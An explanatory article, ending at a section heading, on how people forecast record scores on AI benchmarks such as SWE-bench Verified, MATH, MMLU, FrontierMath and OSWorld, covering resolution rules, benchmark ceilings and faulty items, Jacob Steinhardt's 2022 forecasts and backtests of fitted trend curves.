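# Forecasting record scores on AI benchmarks, and how wide to make the forecast

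## What exactly is predicted in a forecast of a benchmark record?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which developers and independent testers score AI systems. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 real software faults from public Python projects, and a system's score is the share it repairs. The record score, or state of the art, is the best eligible score by any AI system up to a given date. People forecast these records on Metaculus (a website that pools volunteers' forecasts), in prediction markets, and in surveys such as the one that the website AI Digest ran from November 2024 to January 2025, with 421 respondents. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) sets out the survey's questions and rules. For one question, respondents forecast the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by 31 December 2025.

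A full answer to a question about a future benchmark record is a probability distribution over the possible scores. On the closing date, someone looks up the record and settles the question by its stated rules. Forecasters call this step resolution.

### The score on a date and the date of a score

The survey fixed a date and asked for a score. A question can also fix a score and ask for the date: when will some system first reach 90%? These look like different problems, but a single distribution answers both. Write M(t) for the record at time t, and T(s) for the first time that the record reaches the level s. A record cannot fall, since a weaker result tomorrow leaves today's best in place. So if the record reached s at or before t, it is still at least s at t. Conversely, if it is at least s at t, it must have got there by then. The two statements describe the same event, and therefore

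P(T(s) ≤ t) = P(M(t) ≥ s).

Someone who gives a 30% chance to a record of 90% or more at the end of next year must, to be consistent, also give a 30% chance to some system reaching 90% by then. Medians carry over too (the median is the value that the outcome is equally likely to exceed or fall short of). If the median record for 1 July is 80%, then 1 July is the median date for reaching 80%, provided the distribution has no jumps or flat stretches there. The mode, the single most likely outcome, need not carry over. Even if 80% is the most likely record on 1 July, 1 July may not be the most likely date for reaching 80%, because the first depends on how the probability of reaching a score by a given date changes with the score, and the second depends on how it changes with the date.

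Dividing a range of scores by the rate of progress gives the corresponding range of dates. If the record rises two points a month, a range of 20 points corresponds to roughly ten months. Near the top of a test, where the record may rise by only half a point a month, a range of five points also corresponds to ten months. A forecast of when the record will reach a given score must also include the possibility that it never will, which a forecast of the score on a given date doesn't show. If a forecaster thinks there is a 15% chance that faults in the test will permanently keep every system below 95%, the probabilities for all the dates on which the record could reach 95% should add up to 85%.

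All this assumes that the record never falls, but published records sometimes do. The developer IQuestLab announced a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified for its model IQuest-Coder-V1, which would have beaten the 80.9% that OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives as the state of the art. According to AICYBR's *IQuest-Coder-V1*, a review on a small technology site, outdated software images had let the model look up later changes to the code it was supposed to repair. IQuestLab re-ran the test in the official environment and published 76.2%. If a question about when the record would reach 81% had been settled on the day of the announcement, the answer would have been "already reached", even though a question about the record itself, settled after the correction, would have given a score below 81%.

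Re-scoring can also change a whole series at once. The research organisation METR estimates time horizons, which measure the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing a statistical mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A published horizon of ten hours could have become eight with no change to the model. The equation still holds after such a correction if both questions are resolved from the same final list of accepted scores, but it fails if one is resolved using the old figure and the other using the new one.

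### The parts of a distribution

A forecast of a benchmark record can be drawn as a curve over the scores from 0% to 100%, where the area under any stretch of the curve is the probability that the record will fall in that range. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* gives an example for MATH, a collection of problems from school mathematics competitions. The pooled forecast for the middle of 2023 had a median of 76.3%, with a quarter of the probability below 70.71% and a quarter above 79.53%.

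The range between those two marks is a 50% credible interval, meaning the forecaster believes it has a 50% chance of containing the outcome. The curve was lopsided, with the lower mark 5.6 points from the median and the upper one only 3.2. A curve of this shape usually peaks a little above the median. The tails are the thin ends far from the centre, here perhaps everything below 55% or above 90%. If a tail is wide, the forecaster has given large surprises a meaningful probability.

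The record turned out to be 69.6%, about a point below the interval. This miss alone doesn't show that the forecast was bad, since a 50% interval should miss about half the time. Judging intervals takes many questions. Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the outcome, and it should be about 80% for good 80% intervals. Calibration is more general and means that events happen about as often as the forecaster predicts, so events called 30% likely should happen about 30% of the time. Neither measure fully captures the quality of a forecast, because a forecaster can get excellent coverage on 80% intervals by making four of every five absurdly wide and the fifth absurdly narrow.

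The log score punishes that sort of trick. It is the natural logarithm of the probability, or probability density, that the forecast gave to what happened, and higher is better. Suppose that the MATH forecast spread each quarter of its probability evenly. The quarter between 76.3% and 79.53% then had a density of 0.25/3.23, or 0.077 per percentage point, and a record of 78% would have scored ln 0.077 = −2.56. A forecaster who knows nothing and spreads the probability evenly from 0% to 100% has a density of 0.01 everywhere and always scores −4.61. For the actual 69.6%, everything depends on the shape of the bottom quarter. Spread over the ten points below 70.71%, it gives a density of 0.025 and a score of −3.69. Spread over twenty points, it gives −4.38, hardly better than ignorance. A forecaster who had ruled out everything below 70% would have scored minus infinity for an error of less than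 half a point. (Other scoring rules are milder.)

### Whose score, by which rules

A forecast gives probabilities for the number that the question's rules will produce, and people read those rules differently. MATH, for example, takes its problems from contests that forbid calculators. In August 2023 GPT-4 reached 84.3% with a code interpreter, a tool that lets the model write and run small programs, and readers disputed whether this was a new record. Those who objected said that many of the problems become easy for anyone who can try a thousand candidate answers by machine. There was a rule against calculators, but it was in the comments under a different Metaculus question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021), which was about the record by 2025. The two readings gave records almost 15 points apart, while the 50% interval for mid-2023 was less than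 nine points wide.

The number of attempts matters as much as the tools. When OpenAI announced its model o3 in December 2024, it reported 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified. Binksmith and colleagues rejected the figure because it was the best of five attempts, and an engineer at work cannot check several repairs against the hidden tests and keep the one that passes. They put the record at 62%. But when Epoch AI, a research institute that runs and reviews benchmarks, analysed the same survey's results a year later, its table listed 71.7% as the score after o3. For RE-Bench, another test in the survey, made up of seven open-ended machine-learning problems, the organisers accepted the best of 128 half-hour attempts because the whole run cost less than paying the human experts.

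Some rules give the judge much discretion over which systems count. A prediction market that copied the survey's RE-Bench question, *What will be the best normalized score achieved*, admitted any system that works within "realistic deployment constraints" and has no unfair advantage over the human participants. AI Digest had the final say on what qualified. SWE-bench's public leaderboard ranks simple agent loops together with systems that make several attempts and review them. A forecaster who considers only single models will tend to guess too low when the question counts every system on such a leaderboard.

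Even the present record can be uncertain. The survey listed 35% as the best score on Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions. Its organisers did not know that the US AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1, so anyone who extrapolated from the survey's figure started ten percentage points too low.

A model's score on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems, can depend heavily on who measures it. The benchmark became famous when OpenAI claimed that o3 scored about 25%, where earlier models had scored 2%. *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* (Gülen, 2025) reported that Epoch AI tested o3 itself in April 2025 and found about 10%. The versions or the test set-ups may have differed, and OpenAI's head of research had said that the higher figure came from "aggressive" settings, which let the model compute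 for longer. According to Epoch AI, its own highest result for o3 is nearer 18.7%. The survey's organisers, unsure what OpenAI's run had cost, entered 24% as their best guess.

So respondents saw a starting point based on OpenAI's figure, but the question was settled using Epoch's measurements. Someone who expected the record to gain 20 points would have forecast 44% starting from OpenAI's figure and about 39% starting from Epoch's. There is also a reason to distrust a developer's own figure on this test. OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems, as Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains, and it has access to the problems and solutions apart from a holdout set of 50.

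Smaller differences come from how a test is run. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes using 484 of the 500 tasks, because the other 16 do not run reliably on its machines. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 later. Leaving out the 16 tasks could shift a score by at most 3.2 points, and it shifted GPT-5 Mini's by a tenth of a point. A change to the software around the model matters far more. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded that software, along with the token limits, and the scores of the models it re-tested rose significantly.

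### Ceilings, faulty items and tests that change

The highest achievable score on a benchmark is often below 100% because some items are broken. Estimates of that ceiling vary, even for a test that hundreds of people have examined. Epoch AI had put the error rate of SWE-bench Verified at 5 to 10%, which suggests a ceiling of 90 to 95%. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. Reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. Mostly the tests were too narrow and rejected correct fixes; in one case they required a function name that the task description never mentioned. The faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the full set, so if no system could pass them, the highest possible score would be about 83.6%.

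The record kept rising, and Codesota's *SWE-bench*, a page that tracks records, lists 87.6% for Claude Opus 4.7 by April 2026. Memorization is the likely explanation. The audit found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and that every model the auditors probed could reproduce some of the original repairs or task texts, a sign that it had seen them in training. A model that remembers the original repair can supply the odd function name that the test requires. So 84% was not a hard limit, and a forecaster who relied on the audit and gave higher scores zero probability would have scored minus infinity within two months. The episode also shows that the forecast is about the score itself, whether it comes from skill or memory.

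Some forecasts of the record on RE-Bench exceeded the benchmark's estimated maximum score. A score of 0 represents the starting code and 1 represents an expert's reference solution, so scores above 1 are possible. Epoch AI averaged the estimated maximum for each of the seven tasks, which range from 1.25 to 2.53, and got 1.82. Respondents who forecast higher scores may have disagreed with the estimates (the survey's own notes put the limit without time pressure at around 2.0), but Epoch's analyst read the written rationales and suspected that these respondents had not considered the limit at all. The question also specified "the original 7" tasks, but the result that settled it came from only five of them.

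Maintainers can also correct a benchmark while a forecasting question about it is open. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version followed on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350, leaving 338. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch's announcements, reports that scores rose across the board while the ranking of models stayed broadly similar. The record on "FrontierMath" therefore rose that month without any new model. If someone wrote a question before June without naming a version, the forecaster can't be sure which version will count and has to give weight to both.

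OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks such as exporting a spreadsheet, has no stable version. XLANG's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* announced a thorough revision in July 2025, halfway through the period that the AI Digest survey covered. Epoch AI found in a review that the revision had changed most of the task instructions and that the team had altered a further 10% since. Another 10% of tasks depend on live websites; one asks for the cheapest hotel in New York and will fail if the travel site rearranges its page. When a repair makes an impossible task possible, the score rises and looks like progress. The end-of-2025 figure that AI Digest used to settle the forecasts also changed, from 66.3% to 72.6%.

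The same review judged about 10% of OSWorld's tasks to be seriously faulty. If models could not pass any of those tasks, the highest possible score would be about 90%. The record in August 2026 was 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official table. But some of the faulty tasks have graders that accept incorrect solutions, so the record may still rise by a few points.

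METR's time horizons have no such ceiling, but they are measured with error. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged METR's task set from 170 tasks to 228. The upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the central estimate with the old task set, and still 2.3 times with the new one. A forecast of the record horizon normally predicts the central estimate that METR will publish, so its spread has to include METR's measurement error as well as uncertainty about future models.

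A question writer can remove part of this uncertainty by specifying a fixed version of the test. Binksmith and colleagues did this for Cybench by tying their question to the 40 tasks it had in August 2024, regardless of later changes. This works only if somebody still runs the old version when the question resolves.

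## How do forecasters settle on the most likely score?

In July 2022, Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had helped create the MATH benchmark, forecast the record score on MATH for 30 June 2023. He published his reasoning with the forecast, which most forecasters don't do. He and his research group had spent an hour on forecasts for MATH and a second benchmark. They listed considerations, looked up figures, wrote down first guesses, discussed them and revised them. A year later, he graded both the reasoning and the result in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023).

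Forecasters can use the same method for almost any benchmark. They find the current record, measure how fast it has risen, decide how much that pace will slow, list what could cause further gains, estimate the chance that no new record will be set, and compare their forecast with other people's. Most of these steps rest on judgement, and none requires fitting a curve.

### The starting value

Google's language model Minerva had set the record on MATH, 50.3%, less than three weeks earlier. The previous published record was 6.9%. Steinhardt reported in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) that the jump surprised nearly everyone, including the entrants in a contest his group had set up the year before.

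Minerva's score came from two changes. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, started from PaLM, Google's general language model, whose largest version has 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They trained it further on 38.5 billion tokens, or word fragments, of technical text, about half from research papers and half from web pages. They took care to keep the formulas, which ordinary web scraping often strips out. This training raised the largest model's score from 8.8% to 33.6%. Then they had the model write 64 solutions to each problem and took the most common final answer, which raised the score to 50.3%. Voting helps because there are many ways to get a problem wrong, so wrong answers are less likely to agree than right ones.

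Part of the jump only brought the published record up to date. The old 6.9% dated from March 2021, when *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced the benchmark and tested a 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2. When Lewkowycz and colleagues ran davinci-002, a model that OpenAI already offered to the public, it scored 19.1%. So a better system was available before Minerva, but its score on the full test had not yet entered the record. Before taking a published record as the starting value, a forecaster should check whether an existing model would beat it.

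### The past rate, and how much it will slow

Steinhardt calculated the rate from two records, 6.9% on 5 March 2021 and 50.3% on 30 June 2022. He got 2.9 points a month, which would bring the record to 85% after another twelve months. His division is slightly off. A gain of 43.4 points over 15 months would be 2.9 a month, but the dates are just under 16 months apart, which gives 2.7 a month and a result of about 83%.

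The choice of dates matters more than the slip. The published record stayed flat for almost the whole period, then rose 43.4 points at once when Minerva came out. The day before, the same method would have given a rate of zero. The record didn't rise by 2.7 points in any actual month, because that rate is the average of a long flat stretch and one jump.

Steinhardt did not expect that pace to last. On many benchmarks, a huge early gain is followed by smaller ones, and he cited a test on which the record rose from 67% to 86% within two months, then took four more months to pass 90%. Epoch AI's *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* describes a similar pattern in video game speedrunning, where improvements shrink as world records accumulate. But several obvious improvements to Minerva were still untried, so he expected only a mild slowdown on MATH. He guessed that progress would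 continue at 60% of the old pace, which means about 21 points in a year and a record of 71%, or 70% with the corrected rate.

The data don't determine the figure of 60%, which was his judgement. If he had chosen 40%, the forecast would have been between 63% and 64%, and if he had chosen 80%, it would have been nearly 77%. This judgement can move the forecast by 13 points, whereas the error in the division moved it by one. Forecasters can also miss a slowdown. The scenario *AI 2027* predicted that the record on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best score was 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

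### Counting the causes of further progress

A forecast based on a trend can be badly wrong if the trend follows only one cause of progress. In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues found that accuracy on MATH rose very slowly with model size, and calculated that at this rate a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%. A year later, the mid-sized version of Minerva passed 40% with 62 billion, more than a trillion trillion times fewer. The calculation had held everything except size constant. Hendrycks and colleagues did say that large gains would take new algorithms, but they could not easily have guessed which ones. In their tests, models did worse when they wrote out a solution before answering, yet written-out solutions were part of what made Minerva work.

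Steinhardt therefore also asked what could push the record above Minerva's, and by how much.

| Possible improvement | Gain he could easily imagine, in points | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| A better way than voting to choose among solutions | 8 (at most 25) | Many problems had a correct solution among the attempts that lost the vote |
| More training on mathematical text | about 5 | The largest Minerva had trained on 26 billion tokens, less than one pass through the collection |
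| A better-trained base model | 4 | PaLM had seen too little text for its size |
| Better prompts for step-by-step reasoning | 3 to 5 (perhaps 10) | The technique was new and many researchers were working on it |
| A larger model | about 2 | Possible but expensive |
| Cleaner web text | small | Minerva had already fixed the worst losses |

The upper limit of 25 points comes from Minerva's results. Lewkowycz and colleagues had the 62-billion-parameter version write 256 solutions to each problem. For 84.5% of the problems, at least one solution ended in the right answer. Some of those solutions used faulty reasoning, and after allowing for this, the researchers estimated that the model had properly solved more than 68%. Voting gave the right answer for only 43.4%, so always picking out a correct solution would add about 25 points.

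The 4 points for a better base model come from comparing model sizes. Going from 62 to 540 billion parameters, a factor of 8.7, added 7 points. Steinhardt estimated that proper training would help as much as making the model four times bigger. If the gain grows with the logarithm of size, a fourfold increase adds 7 × ln 4 / ln 8.7, or about 4.5 points.

The middle figures in the table add up to about 23 points. Steinhardt expected only some of the improvements to happen, provided that Google or another large organisation tried. He put the 25th percentile of the gain at 14 points, meaning that he saw a 25% chance of a smaller gain. His median was 21 points and his 80th percentile 28, which correspond to scores of 64%, 71% and 78%. These three numbers can't be derived from the list by a formula. The sum would also be too high because the improvements overlap. A better base model makes fewer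 mistakes, which leaves fewer for a better selection method to correct.

He checked the total against Minerva's mistakes. He estimated that about 30% of them were calculation errors, accounting for about 15 points, and that these looked fairly easy to fix. Lewkowycz and colleagues had examined 201 failures of their smallest model and attributed 70 to calculation errors. Other considerations pointed towards smaller gains, since the problems Minerva still failed were harder on average and its training data already included most of the suitable text in existence.

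Steinhardt also considered verifiers, models that grade other models' solutions. A verifier had raised GPT-3's score by about 20 points on a test of primary-school word problems. He doubted that an effective verifier would be easy to make for MATH, whose problems are more varied, or that researchers would seriously try within the year.

### The chance of no new record

All these gains depend on somebody publishing a better result before the deadline. To estimate the chance that nobody would, Steinhardt counted the language models that had set records across many tests since the start of 2019. He found six in three and a half years, or 1.7 a year. If such models appear independently of one another and at a constant average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of k models in a year with an average of λ is

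P(k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!

With λ = 1.7, the chance of none is e^(−1.7), or 18%. The forecaster guessed an average of 1.1 papers a year that specifically improve mathematical reasoning, which gives a 33% chance of none in a given year.

The probability of both events happening would be only 6% if they were independent and 18% if they were perfectly correlated. They are probably correlated, since a year with little progress in language models is likely to bring little progress in mathematical ones. A new model might also appear without anyone testing it on MATH. Steinhardt settled on a 12% chance of no significant progress, by which he meant a gain of less than about 5 points.

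This estimate depends heavily on which models one counts. Counting four instead of six would have raised the 18% to 32%, and counting nine would have lowered it to 8%. The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful, because three of the six had come out since December 2021. If releases were becoming more frequent, 12% was too high.

A chance of no progress lowers the median as well as the bottom of the distribution. Steinhardt's median gain of 21 points assumed some progress. With a 12% chance of none, the overall median falls at the 43rd percentile of that conditional forecast, since 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.43 is about 0.5. Interpolating between his figures gives a gain of about 19 points and a record of 69%. Steinhardt noted that he should adjust downwards for this reason, and perhaps upwards because he had underestimated progress before. He made both adjustments intuitively and stayed at 71%.

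### Comparison with other forecasters

Steinhardt adjusted his numbers to other people's forecasts only after that. The median on Metaculus was 74%, with a quarter of the probability above 83%, so he moved most of his distribution up.

| | First version | After the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Low end | 55% (12th percentile) | 55% (10th percentile) |
| 33rd percentile | 63% | 66% |
| Median | 71% | 73% |
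| 80th percentile | 80% | 84% |
| 90th percentile | 89% | 90% |

The result of this step depends on which other forecasts the forecaster consults. Hypermind, another forecasting platform, had a median of 64.1%. Steinhardt called the difference interesting but did not move his forecast towards Hypermind's. An even average of the two platforms' medians would have been 69%, below his first forecast instead of above it.

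He never named a single most likely score, but his percentiles show roughly where it was. He put 30% of the probability between 73% and 84%, or 2.7% per point, compared with 2.4% per point between 66% and 73% and 2.1% between 55% and 66%. The peak was therefore a little above the median and very flat, so he could have named 70% or 78% as his best guess without contradicting his distribution. This is why the median is usually more informative to quote.

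### A benchmark with a steadier history

The group's second forecast was for MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Steinhardt relied more on the past rate for this forecast, because more teams had reported scores and the record had risen in several steps. Among models that saw only a few example questions, the best score had risen from 43.9% in July 2020 to 60.0% in December 2021 and 67.5% in March 2022. The average gain was 1.2 points a month, and no single result dominates it as Minerva's did on MATH. He thought the period of huge early gains was over, so he expected less of a slowdown, to 75% of the old pace, or 10.8 points in a year. He also saw no reason for researchers to target MMLU specifically and expected most gains to come from better general models.

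Steinhardt used a starting value of 74.2%, above the record of 67.5% held by DeepMind's model Chinchilla. Minerva had scored 75.0% in the 19 scientific and mathematical subjects, against Chinchilla's 54.9%, so a model with both strengths would gain 20.1 × 19/57, or 6.7 points, over the record. Steinhardt gave this a 65% chance. He added the 10.8 points to the starting value and got 85%.

That sum counts some progress twice, because the record's usual rate of increase already includes gains from combining the strengths of existing models. Adding the same 10.8 points to the published record gives only 78%. A separate estimate, 74.2% plus 5 points for other improvements, gave 79%. He leaned towards 83%, then took off a point for the 18% chance that no new general model would appear. His final median was 82%, with a quarter of the probability below 77% and a quarter above 89%. The Metaculus forecast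 was close to this, so he left his unchanged. Hypermind's median was 72.5%, which he thought too low because combining two existing models would beat it.

### How the forecasts turned out

On 30 June 2023 the record on MATH was 69.6%, which fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution. The record on MMLU was 86.4%, at his 66th percentile. GPT-4 held both records. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the MMLU score for a prompt with five example questions and lists 75.2% as the previous best.

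In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-4 further and reported 78.2% on MATH. They reached that score with a verifier, which Steinhardt had thought unlikely. The verifier was a second model that graded each solution and selected the best, and it was trained on some 800,000 steps from model-written solutions that people had labelled good, bad or neutral. But its training data included 4,500 of MATH's 5,000 test problems, and Lightman and colleagues tested the system on the remaining 500. The question's rules excluded systems trained on the test set, so Steinhardt counted the 69.6% that GPT-4 reached with ordinary voting.

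He was both forecaster and judge, which he had himself called a bit sketchy. But the rule was public beforehand, and his forecast would have done well without it, since a record of 78.2% would have fallen at about his 64th percentile. A score on a test with only 500 problems has a standard error of about 2 points, so the difference between his first median of 71% and the outcome could easily be chance. Moving towards Metaculus took his forecast slightly further from the result.

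In his review, Steinhardt tried to explain the gain on MATH, which he put at 18 points, though 69.6 minus 50.3 is 19.3. He credited 4 points to GPT-4's better balance between size and training text, 5 to its greater size and 2 to more training data. He credited another 8 to a training stage that Lightman and colleagues had intended only as formatting. To get the model to put each step on its own line, they had it write solutions to training problems, then trained it on those with the right final answer. A similar procedure had raised another model's score on primary-school problems from 74% to 82%. Steinhardt subtracted a point because the GPT-4 model had trained on much less mathematical text than Minerva.

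The breakdown is plausible but mostly guesswork. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, training data or computing power, so Steinhardt could not know how much each had contributed. But we can check which causes he had listed in advance. He had expected a better-trained base model, a larger one and better step-by-step reasoning. All three probably played a part, although he had expected the better reasoning to come from prompts and it came from training. He had forgotten that larger models usually also train on more data, and that a new model can be worse than its predecessor in some respects. On MMLU, he was right that general scaling would bring most of the gain. He had also allowed for better step-by-step prompting, which existed by then, but nobody had published an MMLU score that used it.

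As Steinhardt pointed out, two good results do not prove that a method works. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would see two independent outcomes both land between the 25th and 75th percentiles only one time in four, and one whose intervals were far too wide would see this more often. These two outcomes were also not independent, because both depended on GPT-4 being released before the deadline. If OpenAI had held it back until July and nobody else had beaten the old MMLU record, the MMLU question would have ended at 75.2%, near his 21st percentile.

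Steinhardt judged that the Metaculus crowd had done slightly better than he had, because it expected a little more progress and he had underestimated MMLU by more than he overestimated MATH. He ranked himself second, followed by the AI experts and then the superforecasters (generalists selected for a strong track record) from a large tournament, and put Hypermind's forecasters last. The tournament had asked about 2024 and 2030, so he could judge its participants only provisionally. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* later reported that both groups, especially the superforecasters, had underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU.

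The slowdown is harder to judge over longer periods. Steinhardt's one-year forecasts were so close to those on Metaculus that he used its medians for later years as a rough guide to what he would believe himself. For MATH these were 83% in mid-2024 and 88% in mid-2025. Barnett's question about the record at the start of 2025 resolved at 94.8%, already well above the median for mid-2025. If a forecaster expects slightly too much slowing, the forecast will be only a little too low in the first year, but the shortfall grows with each further year.

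## How well do fitted trend lines predict later scores?

Steinhardt had to guess how much progress on MATH would slow down. A forecaster who fits a curve to past scores instead gets the slowdown from the curve's shape and the pace from the data, but still has to choose the shape, the scores to include and the date to start counting from. These choices can affect the forecast as much as Steinhardt's guess did.

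### Why forecasters fit an S-curve

A straight line through past scores sooner or later passes 100%. Forecasters therefore usually fit an S-curve, also called a logistic curve or sigmoid:

y = σ(a·t + b), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here y is the score as a fraction of 1, t is the date, a is the pace, and b moves the curve earlier or later. Converting each score to log-odds, which have no floor or ceiling, turns the curve into a straight line, ln(y/(1−y)) = a·t + b. The score passes 50% at t = −b/a. Progress in percentage points is fastest there and slows towards both ends. If a is 0.1 per month, the score rises 2.5 points a month at 50%, but only 0.9 at 90% and 0.2 at 2%.

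An S-curve also makes sense for a typical benchmark, which has a few very easy tasks, a few very hard ones and many in between. If models improve steadily, scores rise fastest while the models are learning to solve the tasks of medium difficulty. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that real scores roughly follow an S-curve over time.

However, a curve fitted before its midpoint predicts later scores poorly. Suppose the record on a test of 100 tasks rises from 2% to 4% in six months. If the log-odds keep rising at this rate, the record reaches 50% after another 27 months. If the later model had solved one more task, the forecast would be 19 months, and with one task fewer it would be 50 months. Now suppose the record rises from 50% to 60% in six months. At that rate in log-odds, it reaches 90% after another 27 months, and one task more or fewer changes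 the forecast only to 23 or 30 months.

Early scores also can't show where the curve will level off. If the highest possible score is L, the curve is y = L·σ(a·t + b), which is approximately L·e^b·e^(a·t) while scores are low. The data then determine the product L·e^b, but not L and b separately. A curve that flattens at 50% and one that flattens at 100% can fit the early scores equally well if the first has a larger b. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives this as a reason for not fitting a logistic trend to time horizons, whose growth has not yet slowed.

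When a test has no scores yet, a forecaster has only its description to work from. Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025, *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*) asked language models to predict how GPT-4 and GPT-4o had scored on tests, using only descriptions of the tests. GPT-5 predicted best, with an average error of almost 15 points, compared with 21 to 23 points for guessing the overall average every time. Seven doctoral students made 140 such predictions, with an average error of 19.6 points.

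### From date to capability to score

Forecasters can make up for a short series of scores by borrowing information from other tests. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared direct fits with a method that does this in two steps. The first step fits a straight line from a model's release date t to a measure of its general capability z:

z = c·t + d

This line uses only frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model had beaten. The second step fits an S-curve from capability to the score on the test in question:

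y = σ(g·z + k)

Here they used all models, assuming that weak and strong ones lie on the same curve. Substituting the first equation into the second gives y = σ(gc·t + gd + k), which is again an S-curve in time. The extra step therefore leaves the shape of the forecast unchanged but uses far more data to estimate its pace and position. Even mediocre models that never held a record can help show how capability translates into scores.

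Pimpale and colleagues tried two measures of capability. One was the first principal component, the weighted combination of scores on several tests that best captures the differences between models. Earlier research found that it accounts for about 80% of the variation. The other was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. Elo ratings have no maximum, whereas a principal component stops rising once models have mastered all the tests in it. But an Elo rating only measures a model relative to the others in the pool, which keeps changing.

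They also tried training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, in place of the release date. Each input could be used directly or through either of the two capability measures, which made six methods to compare.

To test the methods, they took 38 models with scores on six benchmarks and divided them by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, then fitted it to the first three and predicted the fourth. This procedure, called an expanding-window backtest, prevents a method from using results that came later. They measured the errors on frontier models only. The figures below are root-mean-square errors, which give large misses extra weight; 0.10 means a typical miss of about 10 percentage points.

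| Capability measure in between | Starting from release date | Starting from training compute |
|---|---|---|
| None (direct S-curve) | 0.125 | 0.119 |
| Elo rating | 0.095 | 0.197 |
| Principal component | 0.082 | 0.105 |

For forecasts from the release date, going through Elo cut the error by a quarter, and going through the principal component cut it by a third. But going from compute through Elo gave the worst result of all. The ranking is less certain than the three decimal places imply, because each group contained only a few frontier models, sometimes none, and some test periods lasted just two months. The better methods missed by 8 to 10 points over short periods, but the backtest provides little evidence about their accuracy a year ahead.

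The release date predicted scores well here only because the test was limited to frontier models. When Pimpale and colleagues predicted the scores of all 38 models, the release date was the worst of the four predictors, with an error of 0.146, compared with 0.068 for the principal component. Developers release small, cheap models all the time, so the date alone is a poor predictor of an ordinary model's score.

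### The forecasts for January 2026

In February 2025 Pimpale and colleagues forecast scores on three benchmarks that require a model to run commands and edit files. They predicted Elo from date, then benchmark scores from Elo. They chose Elo over the more accurate principal component because nearly every public frontier model had a rating. They could not use compute, because developers had mostly stopped disclosing it.

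There are two kinds of forecast because scores on these tests depend heavily on elicitation, the effort that goes into getting the best out of a model. The low-elicitation forecasts for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench use scores from 17 models run in the same simple software, with two command shells, a file editor and a limit of 50 messages. The high-elicitation forecasts add the best results from public leaderboards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the simple software and 62.2% in the best public set-up.

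The last column gives the records at the end of 2025, as used for the AI Digest survey.

| Benchmark | Low-elicitation forecast | High-elicitation forecast | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.13 |

The high forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 6 points too high, a smaller error than the backtest suggested. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low, because their method did not account for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A likely reason the forecast was too high instead is that they assumed a ceiling of 100%. Epoch AI's error estimate implied a ceiling of 90 to 95%, and shrinking the curve to fit under it lowers the forecast from 87% to between 78 and 83%. The high-elicitation curve also mixed results from simple and elaborate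 software, so part of its slope may have come from better software rather than better models.

On Cybench the high-elicitation forecast was 16 points too low. It was only 11 points above the other forecast, compared with 33 on SWE-benchVerified, because few people had yet tried to get the best out of models on Cybench. Some of the later rise probably came from people putting in that effort, and some from models improving faster than the trend, but the figures don't show how much each contributed.

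The RE-Bench comparison is the least like-for-like. The forecast of 0.73 relied on METR's scores for eight models, and METR had said it spent little effort on elicitation. The forecast was therefore never meant to predict the record, and some of the 0.40 gap would have existed even if the trend had held exactly.

Pimpale and colleagues also forecast dates, and got their ranges by refitting the curves to 10,000 random resamples of their data. Their best guess was that RE-Bench scores would reach 1, the experts' level, in December 2026, with a 95% range from August 2025 to May 2033. The record passed 1 about a year before the best guess, but within the range. Resampling shows how much the forecast depends on having so few models, but it can't show what happens if developers find a new way to improve models, which the next section covers.

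### Epoch's Capabilities Index
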